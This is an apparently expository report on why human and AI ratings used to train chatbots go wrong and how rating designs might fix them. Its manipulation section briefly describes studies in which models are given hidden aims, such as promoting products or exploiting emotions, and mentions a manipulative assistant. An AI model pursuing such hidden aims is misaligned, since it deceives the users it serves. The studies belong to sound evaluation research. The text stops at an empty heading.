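Training strengthens whatever raters reward, including their mistakes. To get better ratings, a developer could have more people rate each answer, hire raters who know the subject, or use an LLM judge. Which of these helps depends on why the current ratings are wrong.

### What more raters can fix

A rating can be split into three parts:

rating = truth + shared error + individual error

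Shared error affects every rater in the same way, as when they all trust a confident tone. Individual error is one person's slip or whim. If a developer averages n ratings whose individual errors are independent, the variance of the error is

S + I / n

where S is the variance of the shared error and I that of the individual error. With S = 0.2 and I = 0.8, the variance falls from 1 with one rater to 0.36 with five and 0.21 with 100, but never below 0.2.

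Majority votes have the same limit. Suppose raters label answers as accurate or inaccurate, and their mistakes on any given answer are independent. The table shows how often the majority is right:

| Number of raters | Each is right 60% of the time on every answer | Each is right 45% of the time on every answer | Each is right 90% of the time on half the answers and 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
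| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% | 51% |

Adding raters makes the majority more accurate if each rater does better than chance on every answer, and less accurate if each does worse. In the last column, half the answers might contain plausible errors that most people miss. A single rater is right 60% of the time overall, as in the first case, but the majority gets worse as the developer adds raters because it is wrong more often about the difficult half. A developer who knows only the overall 60% can't tell whether paying for more raters will help.

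Small crowds did well on news headlines because many of the raters' mistakes differed from person to person. Plausible errors in a chatbot's confident answer are more likely to fool most raters.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined *HelpSteer2* and MultiPref, two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. After setting aside cases where everyone had called a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of *HelpSteer2*'s.

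The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labelled the causes. A single disagreement could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%. These were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
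| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Made-up information and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreements therefore involved something other than a mistake in an answer. But the last row doesn't show how often answers contained errors, because an error causes no disagreement if every rater misses it or every rater catches and penalises it. The labels are also partly a matter of judgement, since the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58).

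For differences of taste, more raters give a better estimate of what the majority likes. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a large enough panel will nearly always choose the short one, and the preferences of the other 40% won't affect the label. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as firmly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. They also trained a reward model to predict an average score and how much people will differ. It predicted choices about as accurately as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and was somewhat better at spotting divisive comparisons. It ranked a randomly chosen divisive comparison as more divisive than a non-divisive one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing.

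Agreement can also indicate how strongly people prefer an answer. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to put a larger gap between two answers' scores when raters agree more, and find that it learns more from the same amount of data. The method compares agreement only within groups of similar items, to limit other influences on it. This should work well for preferences but could be dangerous for accuracy. If every rater prefers an answer that wrongly puts Somnel's gain at forty minutes, the method would treat their shared mistake as an especially strong preference.

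### Expert and crowd labels on the same answers

Hiring experts can reduce errors that raters share because they don't know the subject. A sleep researcher would doubt that a sleeping tablet saves forty minutes, but a hundred people who know nothing about sleeping tablets might not.

Each MultiPref comparison has labels from two crowd workers and two people classed as experts, partly because of their education. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the two groups. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so the paper concentrates on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The two groups' labels still differed in 23.6% of these comparisons. They preferred opposite answers in 9.2%, and in the rest one group chose a tie.

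Some of this difference would arise even if expertise made no difference. Suppose that 80% of all raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. Two raters then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If two pairs of raters are each unanimous, the chance that they name opposite winners is

(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / 0.68² = 0.11

This is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref. Jha doesn't compare crowd workers with other crowd workers, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from expertise. The unanimous cases are also likely to be easier, and the groups may differ more on the rest.

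Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, an older set of comparisons that both its creators and recruited experts had labelled. In 246 comparisons where the raters within each group all agreed, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups could claim expertise, so calling raters "experts" doesn't settle whose labels a developer should trust.

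MultiPref also contains separate judgements of truthfulness, but Jha analysed only overall preference. Experts who prefer shorter answers than crowd workers do aren't necessarily better at finding false claims. There is better evidence that skilled raters help with faithfulness, since professional writers caught many more errors in summaries than MTurk workers did. But Wen's evaluators, who were better qualified than most crowd raters, still approved many wrong answers when they had little time. Raters who know a subject can easily spot some errors, but they still need to look up figures.

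### Why rankings can survive when labels don't

Despite these differences, expert and crowd labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. The same was true of MT-Bench's six models.

Suppose crowd workers and experts disagree on 100 of 1,000 comparisons between two models, and in those 100 the crowd always chooses the longer answer. If each model wrote the longer answer in 50 of them, each loses 50 wins and gains 50 others when experts replace the crowd, so its win rate stays the same.

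A reward model would change a great deal depending on which group's labels it was trained on. The crowd preferred the longer answer in all 100 of these comparisons, and the experts preferred the shorter one every time. Because a reward model learns from the features of each answer, it would learn opposite preferences about length from the two sets of labels. If the reversals were unrelated to any feature, they would mostly add noise. Jha suggests that reward models inherit the differences between groups of raters, but didn't train any to test this.

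The identical rankings were also partly luck. Jha found that switching rater groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two of MultiPref's models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha repeatedly redrew the comparisons at random, at least one model changed place in 28% of the draws. Jha estimates that this chance would rise to 86% for ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, and to nearly 100% for twenty. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

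### AI judges as raters

An LLM judge can read a long source in seconds and costs far less than an expert. But it can make the same errors as the people whose judgements it learned from, and as other models.

Jha had three openly available models, two from Alibaba and one from Google, judge samples of MultiPref. Counting only comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order, all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The largest gap was 53.8% agreement with the crowd against 46.9% with the experts, and the smallest was 46.9% against 43.2%. How often a judge agrees with humans therefore depends on which humans supplied the labels. The models may have agreed more with the crowd because developers had trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data.

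The judges were also inconsistent, switching to the other answer in 24% to 45% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. A developer can catch this by running each comparison twice, once in each order. Preferences that don't depend on order, such as one for longer answers, need a different check.

### How many opinions is a panel of AI judges worth?

Developers often combine several AI judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, using a standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a panel:

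effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine, and if it is 1, they count as one. On a task where the judges decided how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it followed from it or contradicted it, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

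The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a set of paired answers with known correct choices, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges and did slightly worse than its best member (92.7% against 95.5%). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

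Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six independent ones, which suggests that people's mistakes are more varied than AI judges' mistakes. But Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If most of those annotators made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The comparison therefore can't reveal errors that most people share, which are the errors that matter most for crowd ratings.

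Newer judges also seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median verdict of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate individual judge, and was significantly worse on *HelpSteer2*. To find out which judge is most accurate, a developer needs some trusted answers to test them on.

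Panels can still help on some tasks. *GPBam* (2026), a set of German law exam questions, cites earlier work that gave three models the full marking materials. Combining the models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa over the best single model. The materials may have removed some shared errors and left mainly differences in strictness, which averaging can reduce.

### Accuracy is easier with an answer key

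AI judges do well when someone has already worked out what a good answer should contain. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote a checklist for each of several demanding professional tasks, and human experts and AI judges then decided which items each answer met. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. Two AI judges agreed with the experts about equally well (0.603 and 0.605), while a third agreed slightly less (0.535).

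*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave an AI judge and two human raters the official answer to each question about legislation. The raters were not legal specialists, but they agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.88). The AI judge matched the human verdict in 88.3% of cases. It rejected 97% of the answers that people called incorrect, but also 15% of those they called correct, often because an answer was true but not specific enough.

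These results show that an AI judge can compare an answer with an answer key, but not that it could identify the right answer without one, as it would have to for most open-ended requests.

On tasks that require more judgement, AI judges can agree with one another without matching human ratings. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three AI judges rate legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. The AI judges agreed with each other far more than the people did, but their scores followed a different pattern from the people's. Both groups ranked the three experimental settings in the same order, so the AI scores were more useful for comparing settings than for judging a particular piece of reasoning.

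### Flattery, framing and manipulation

Sycophancy includes giving up a claim when the user objects. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an AI judge to label what happened to a model's claim after the user disagreed. The judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did (kappa 0.52 versus 0.54), but both figures are moderate, so the labels are uncertain. For example, a model that says "You may be right, although the trial found nine minutes" has partly kept its claim and partly conceded.

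Persuasion strategies are related to framing because they include what a speaker chooses to stress. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), an expert checked 100 labels that a language model had given to messages asking for charitable donations, and confirmed 84 of them. The expert saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. A separate comparison of the model's labels with existing human labels, using only three broad categories, gave a kappa of 0.507.

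Neither check tests whether an AI judge detects a missing fact. Slant may be especially hard for AI judges to detect, because Americans saw nearly all the models in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study as leaning the same way. A judge with that leaning could rate text that shares it as neutral, and a panel of such judges would agree.

AI judges detect manipulation much better when their instructions describe what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had small language models write answers with ten kinds of hidden aim, including promoting a product, exploiting emotions and inventing a consensus. They added an equal number of ordinary answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified 89% of the answers correctly when its instructions described the kind of hidden aim, and 80% when they didn't. Without the description, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the answers with a hidden aim,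 while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of the ordinary ones.

These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than real use, because the hidden aims were obvious and half of all answers had one. If only 5% of answers had a hidden aim, about 32% of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct with a description and 18% without one.

People's labels of manipulation are also an unreliable standard for testing AI judges. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an AI judge's manipulation ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57, but the sample was only 17 conversations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Akbulut and colleagues collected labels of manipulative tactics from crowd workers, experts and an AI judge. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 between experts and the AI judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than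 chance, between experts and crowd workers. The AI judge agreed with the experts more than the crowd workers did, but still too little to replace the experts.

The same judge did find manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The judge's task was easier because it had a list of eight tactics to look for, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Flattery and comfort were not on the list, so a judge using it could miss much of what Sabour's manipulative assistant did.

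## Does asking about each property separately work?

A developer can change the question rather than the raters, replacing "Which answer is better?" with separate questions about accuracy, framing and manipulation. The developer can put all of them to one rater, give each to a different rater, or write pairs of texts that differ in only one property. Each of these designs separates the properties more than the one before, but none prevents all three sources of confounding: the halo effect, inference from cues and the effort of checking.

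### Several questions to one rater

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked the same crowd workers about helpfulness and safety separately. The workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence and invasion of privacy. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. If workers could name only one winner, they would have to decide which property matters more.

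Dai and colleagues also collected single overall preferences on answers from the project's first round. Workers agreed on these 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. If chance agreement was 50%, kappa was 0.23 for the single preference, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. All three values are low, but agreement was higher when workers judged helpfulness and safety separately.

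Agreement can rise like this even if nobody judges either property more accurately. Suppose that two workers who apply the same standard agree 68% of the time. When asked for an overall preference, half of the workers go by helpfulness and half by safety. If both standards favour the same answer, agreement stays at 68%. If they favour opposite answers, two workers with the same standard still agree 68% of the time, but two with different standards agree only 32% of the time, which averages 50%. With such conflicts in a third of the comparisons, overall agreement is

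(2/3) × 0.68 + (1/3) × 0.50 = 0.62

This is close to the figure for the single preference. Separate questions would raise agreement back to 68% just because workers would know which standard to use.

That makes the labels more useful, but it doesn't show that workers judged the two properties separately. If every worker picked the longer answer for both questions, agreement would be 100% on each and the two sets of labels would be identical.

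Workers also agreed with the researchers more often when asked separate questions. Agreement was at least 90% in spot checks, compared with less than 80% for the single preference. But a batch of labels had to reach 90% agreement to be accepted, so the higher figure partly reflects that requirement.

The training results are better evidence that the labels separate the two properties. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the harmlessness labels. They then trained a language model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. When they used the single overall preference instead, helpfulness improved notably but harmlessness improved much less. The harmlessness labels therefore probably contained information that the overall preference lacked. But the two runs used different training methods, so asking separate questions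 may not explain the whole difference.

Asking one rater several questions makes clear which property to judge, but all three sources of confounding remain. The rater still forms one impression of the text before answering anything, relies on the same cues for each question, and has less time for each. Dai and colleagues found that workers could struggle to understand "artificially decoupled" dimensions, and wrote guides with examples to help them. Accuracy and framing should be even harder to separate. Raters can see that a refusal is safe but unhelpful, whereas a wrong figure and a missing fact both look normal to someone who hasn't read the source.

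### What written reasons can prove

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also scored two answers on five attributes, chose the better one and wrote down why. Their guidelines put following instructions first and correctness second, followed by formatting and clarity. The NVIDIA researchers used a language model to classify the written reasons. It classified 5.9% as mentioning style, which the researchers took as a sign that annotators had focused on "substance".

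"Style" here covered only traits such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive. The researchers counted "well written" (38.0% of reasons), "concise" (19.7%) and "structured" (13.5%) under other headings. One of the example justifications in the guidelines cites "style and formatting" as the reason for a slight preference. The 5.9% therefore shows that annotators rarely mentioned tone, but not that they ignored presentation.

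Tone may have affected annotators even though they rarely mentioned it. Only 0.3% of their reasons mentioned how authoritative an answer sounded, yet Hosking's experiments suggest that an assertive tone hides errors from raters. A rater who misses an error for this reason can't report it. The order of the answers may also have affected annotators' choices. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If order did play a part, hardly anyone would have given it as a reason.

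Annotators had also just scored correctness and coherence, so those terms were fresh in their minds when they explained their choice. A written reason shows what a rater considers a good justification, which may differ from what caused the choice. Reasons are most useful when they include something a developer can check. For example, "the trial found nine minutes, not forty" shows that the rater looked at the trial, while "more accurate" could be a guess.

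### A different rater for each question

If one person judges only accuracy and another only framing, neither can carry a score over from one question to the other. This removes the part of the halo effect that comes from a rater's wish to give consistent scores. Each rater can also spend more time on their question if the developer pays for it.

Impressions and cues that most raters share still affect their answers to every question. Raters can also answer a different question from the one they were asked, as Hosking's raters may have done when they reported factual errors in texts that were merely off topic.

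In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) asked visitors to a public website only which of two texts for the same writing task was "sloppier". "Slop" is a common term for stiff, repetitive AI writing. Visitors didn't see the models' names and could mark both texts. The researchers also scored 18 models mechanically on four features: exceeding the requested length, reusing the same opening words, writing paragraphs of uniform length, and relying on stock constructions.

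A higher voter rating meant cleaner writing, so if votes and mechanical scores measured the same thing, ratings would have had a clearly negative correlation with measured slop. The correlation was −0.115, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to +0.37. The true relationship could therefore be anywhere from moderately negative to moderately positive, and Roongta and colleagues conclude that the result supports neither an association nor its absence.

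The voter ratings were very noisy, with only 142 to 181 recorded comparisons per model. In a simulation where all 18 models were equally sloppy, 90% of ratings fell within a certain range. That is equivalent to about 16 of the 18 models, and 15 of the actual ratings fell within it. More votes alone wouldn't fix the noise, because under the rating formula used, recent votes keep shifting the ratings however many votes there are. Roongta and colleagues recommend using the Bradley-Terry method instead, and including about 46 models to make the confidence interval roughly 40% narrower.

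Even perfect voters might not have matched the mechanical score. To measure repeated openings, the researchers compared up to ten texts by one model on the same task, but a voter saw only one text from each model. People also disagree about what "slop" means. In an earlier study that Roongta and colleagues cite, kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from −0.15 to 0.29 between pairs of annotators. A question about a single property can still leave raters to define it, as "Is this text manipulative?" would.

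### Texts that differ in one property

A developer can control the texts as well as the question. For example, two copies of an answer about Somnel could differ only in whether they give the gain as nine minutes or forty. Length, layout, tone and topic would be the same, so they couldn't explain a difference between the ratings.

Suppose that a share d of raters can tell which figure is right and everyone else guesses. The share who pick the accurate copy is then

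p = d + (1 − d)/2

so d = 2p − 1. If 65% pick the accurate copy, about 30% of raters could tell. If only 35% pick it, the guessing assumption is wrong, and raters are probably drawn to the more impressive figure. A single edit can therefore introduce a cue of its own. The developer can test for this with a second pair in which the accurate figure is the larger one.

Framing needs more careful editing. Deleting the sentence about drowsiness also shortens the text, so a rater may mark it down for its length. The developer should instead replace the sentence with a less important one of equal length, such as one naming the city where the trial took place. Matching works less well for manipulation, because a developer can add or remove a line such as "Order tonight" but can't change the writer's aim by editing the text.

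Matched texts stop differences in length or tone from distorting the comparison, but they don't help raters check anything. Without the trial report, most raters can only guess whether the correct figure is nine or forty. Seeing the copies side by side also makes the task easier than normal, because the one difference stands out. Showing each rater only one copy and comparing group averages better reflects ordinary rating, but it requires more raters.

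A developer can also train a reward model on matched pairs. If both texts are equally long, the model can't use length to predict the rater's choice, so it has to use another difference. It may still learn something narrow, such as a preference for small numbers, unless the pairs contain many kinds of error.

### Testing whether the ratings are separate

A developer can look for signs that raters judged properties separately by correlating their existing scores for different properties. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) used such correlations to argue that evaluations of generated text need several criteria. But correlations of this kind are ambiguous, as they were for the *HelpSteer* ratings.

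The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a stronger test, which measures each property by at least two methods. Suppose that a developer has 300 answers. Crowd raters score each one for accuracy and balance. Separately, trained checkers with the source documents count false claims and important omissions, and the developer turns these counts into scores where higher is better. The correlations might look like this:

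| | Crowd: accuracy | Crowd: balance | Checkers: accuracy | Checkers: balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: accuracy | (0.80) | | | |
| Crowd: balance | 0.65 | (0.75) | | |
| Checkers: accuracy | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Checkers: balance | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a method would reproduce its own scores if the developer repeated it. They are high, so a developer who checked only consistency would be satisfied.

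The crowd's scores correlate with the checkers' at 0.35 for accuracy and 0.25 for balance. If crowd and checkers were measuring the same two properties, these should be the highest correlations outside the brackets, but the highest is 0.65, between the crowd's own scores for accuracy and balance. Dividing 0.65 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.80 × 0.75) corrects for noise and gives 0.84, so the crowd gave nearly the same judgement twice. The checkers' scores for the two properties correlate at only 0.20, so most of the crowd's 0.65 probably comes from a general impression or from cues.

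The crowd's balance scores also correlate slightly more with the checkers' accuracy scores (0.30) than with the checkers' balance scores (0.25). With 300 answers, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1, so that difference could be chance, but the gap between 0.65 and 0.25 is far too large to be chance. If the crowd had separated the properties, the table might show correlations of 0.60 between crowd and checkers on the same property and about 0.20 everywhere else.

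*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies the matrix to automatic measures of text quality, warns that such tests can show whether scores reflect underlying properties, and how many, but not which ones. If the checkers also trusted a confident tone, their accuracy scores would match the crowd's because of tone rather than accuracy. The two methods should therefore have different weaknesses, so an LLM judge trained on crowd preferences would be a poor second method.

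Few datasets allow this test for framing, because it needs a second measure of framing, which even Soprano's dataset lacks.

### Who should judge which property?

Separate questions also let a developer choose different raters for each property. Coyne argues that developers should do this because a rater's judgement can count for different reasons. A rater may stand in for the developer ("extension"), know something about the matter ("evidence"), or have a right to help decide as a representative of the public ("authority"). Evidence can concern facts or what a community thinks. Each role calls for different raters, questions and ways of combining the answers:

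| Role of the rater | Whom to choose | Example of a question | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | One verdict, usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | One verdict, usually by majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | The share who say yes |
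| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | By a rule that is fair to those affected |

Coyne classes factual accuracy under evidence, since a medicine's correct dose doesn't depend on anyone's preference. Style falls mainly under extension, because a company may choose how its product sounds. Whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy falls under authority, because reasonable people disagree and the decision affects them.

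A developer who recruits a representative panel and then removes everyone who disagrees with the company's own labels has mixed the roles, and the panel is no longer representative. Vague instructions, such as OpenAI's, can also mix the roles, which lowers agreement even when everyone is careful.

Coyne doesn't assign framing or manipulation to a role, and each seems to need more than one role. Whether a summary left out the drowsiness figure is a factual question, but a representative sample should judge whether the omission matters, because that depends on what readers care about. Similarly, anyone with the text can look for an appeal to guilt, but a company or the public has to decide whether a chatbot may use one.

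Combining separate ratings still requires a rule for conflicts, such as when the more accurate answer is also the more slanted one. Coyne leaves this open, but points out that raters already weigh the properties implicitly when they give an overall preference. Dai and colleagues handled the conflict between helpfulness and safety by setting a limit on harm, which makes the tradeoff explicit, though the developer still decides it.

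The argument is about whose judgement should count, not whether people can judge each property separately. Even a well-chosen panel can mistake a careful tone for balance, so a developer needs both the right raters and a design that limits confounding.

### A rating form for one paragraph

Suppose that a chatbot writes the following about Somnel:

> In Somnel's only trial, 200 people took the tablet and fell asleep nineteen minutes sooner on average than people who took a placebo. You've put up with this long enough, and your family suffers after every bad night. Order tonight.

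The correct figure is nine minutes, and the paragraph omits that one in five people felt drowsy the next morning. A different group of raters answers each column of this form, and every question also has the option "I can't tell":

| | Accuracy | Framing | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | People who can read a trial report | A representative sample of likely users | People who have practised on examples of pressure and ordinary advice |
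| Material | The paragraph and the trial report | The paragraph with "nineteen" corrected to "nine", and a list of the trial's main findings | The corrected paragraph, with the drowsiness figure added |
| First question | Does the report contradict anything in the paragraph? Copy both passages. | Which findings on the list does the paragraph leave out? | Does the paragraph urge the reader to act for any reason other than what the tablet does? Copy the words. |
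| Second question | Did you find every figure in the report? | Would any missing finding affect your decision to try Somnel? | Does the paragraph give a reason for acting tonight? |
| Expected answers | Yes, "nineteen" and "nine"; yes | Next-morning drowsiness; no single correct answer | Yes, "your family pays for every bad night"; no |

The framing raters see the correct figure so that the factual error can't lower their opinion of the paragraph's balance. For the same reason, the manipulation raters see a version without the error or the omission. Copying out passages takes more effort than ticking a box, but it shows the developer whether a rater found the problem or only disliked the text. Raters can answer "I can't tell" instead of guessing from tone.

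For the second framing question, the developer should record the share of raters who say yes, because people can reasonably differ about how much drowsiness matters. Raters may be bad at predicting their own decisions. A more reliable but more expensive method is to show one group the paragraph with the drowsiness figure and another group the paragraph without it, then compare how many in each would try the tablet.

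The manipulation column records pressure, which isn't always manipulation. The developer has to add facts that raters can't see, such as whether the chatbot had instructions to sell Somnel and whether its owner earns a commission. The developer should add these facts after the raters have answered, because raters who knew them beforehand might find pressure in every sentence.

Forms like this are expensive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2021 accuracy protocol that produced high agreement, but each 300-word text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. If cost is proportional to length, the accuracy column alone would cost about $4 for this 41-word paragraph, or $40,000 for 10,000 similar ones. Splitting the paragraph into single claims would change the cost.

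Before paying for that many, a developer can test the form on two copies of a text that differ only in one number, so that some framing raters see "nineteen" and others see "nine". If the two groups' answers differ, the factual error is affecting ratings of framing, and the developer needs to keep correcting the text before raters see it. If they don't differ in a large enough sample, the developer can skip that step.

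## Does judging smaller units, with evidence, help?

A rater judging the accuracy of a long answer can skim it and go by its tone. A developer can make this harder by splitting the answer into claims, having raters check each claim against a source, and combining the results into a score.

### From claims to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes: "In a trial, 200 people took Somnel and fell asleep forty minutes sooner than people on a placebo. One in five felt drowsy the next morning, but it's safe to drive by noon." A person or a language model splits this into claims that make sense on their own and finds the passage of the trial report that bears on each. A rater then compares them:

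| Claim | What the trial report contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people took Somnel in a trial | The same number | Supported |
| They fell asleep forty minutes sooner than people on a placebo | A difference of nine minutes | Contradicted |
| One in five felt drowsy the next morning | The same proportion | Supported |
| People who take Somnel can drive safely by noon | Nothing about driving | Unsupported |

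The report supports two of the four claims, so the answer scores 50%. But this score is easy to inflate. If the chatbot added four safe statements, such as "Many people sleep badly", the score would rise to 75% (6 of 8) even though both faults remained.

A developer could instead reject any answer with a faulty claim, but then raters' mistakes add up. If raters wrongly flag 5% of sound claims, a sound answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). A third option is to give serious errors more weight, which requires someone to decide what counts as serious.

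### Comparing two answers claim by claim

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for comparing two answers claim by claim. GPT-4o splits both answers into claims, and the interface fades the claims that seem less relevant to the user's request and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original texts, but they get no outside evidence.

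The splitting doesn't always preserve a sentence's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the interface splits a statement that an actor "has written and directed two short films" into "He has written two short films" and "He has directed two short films". Both would also be true of someone who wrote two films and directed two others.

Shi and colleagues first ran a simulation without human raters. GPT-4o scored 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness, either as whole texts or claim by claim. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into choices, multiplying the difference between two scores by a number, β.

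A simulated rater with a higher β picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably. The full method, with ranking and linking, was the most accurate at every level of β.

Part of this advantage may be an artefact. The paper describes the claim scores as averages, but its formula adds them up. If β is 1 and GPT-4o scores answer A 0.8 and answer B 0.6 as whole texts, the simulated rater picks A 55% of the time. If each answer has ten claims, and each claim scores 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, the totals are 8 and 6. The rater then picks A 88% of the time, although GPT-4o's judgement hasn't improved.

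The user study is better evidence. Each of 160 people from Prolific compared five pairs of answers with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. They chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one (p = 0.03), but took 18 seconds longer on average. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and some commented that the new interface made them more confident. Shi and colleagues don't compare the ratings for the two interfaces, and used them only to exclude the most certain participants. Among the remaining 138, the accuracy gap was 6.4 percentage points.

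The study counted a participant's choice as correct if it matched the preference recorded in HH-RLHF, regardless of which answer was more accurate. If the original annotator had believed a confident falsehood, a participant who spotted it and chose the other answer would have been marked wrong. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, none of which required specialist knowledge. It therefore shows that splitting answers into claims can make raters more consistent in choosing the more helpful answer, but not that it helps them find factual errors.

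In a smaller test, 36 people used the full interface and two reduced versions. They matched the recorded preference in about 72 of 108 comparisons with the full version, 71 without the links and 68 without the fading, so it's unclear whether either feature improves accuracy.

### Professional error marking and crowd scores

Machine translation researchers have been comparing single scores with detailed error marking for longer. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators highlighted each error in texts from WMT, an annual translation competition, and labelled its type and severity. A major error usually counted 5 points and a minor one 1, so a sentence with one major and two minor errors scored 7. Lower scores were better.

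The resulting rankings had little in common with WMT's own. For Chinese to English, where WMT used crowd workers, the correlation between the two was negative. Freitag and colleagues also collected single scores from 0 to 6, both from crowd workers and from professionals. This makes it possible to separate the effect of error marking from the effect of hiring professionals. The table shows where each method ranked two translations that people had written:

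| Method | English to German, a deliberately free translation | Chinese to English, an ordinary translation |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's ratings | 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers, single score | 5th of 10 | 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, single score | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, error marking | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |

Professionals ranked all the human translations above all the machine ones, whether they marked errors or gave a single score. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the method for ranking systems. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

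Error marking made more difference to individual passages, where its scores correlated with the professionals' single scores at only about 0.5. That matters for training because a reward model learns from individual answers. But Freitag and colleagues treated the error marks as the standard, so their study can't show which method was closer to the truth. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the professionals agreed with each other more when marking errors than when giving single scores, with agreement on error marking of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English.

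In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a later and simpler version of the method, annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then give an overall score. The paper reports similar quality in less time, without highly trained annotators. However, one of its two groups of annotators marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the other, so the marks still depend heavily on who makes them.

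In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a program mark likely errors before annotators reviewed the translations. This cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds at the same quality, and annotators showed little tendency to accept the program's marks blindly. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that rating quality improved when experts revised earlier marks, whether a person or a program had made them.

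### Training on marked errors

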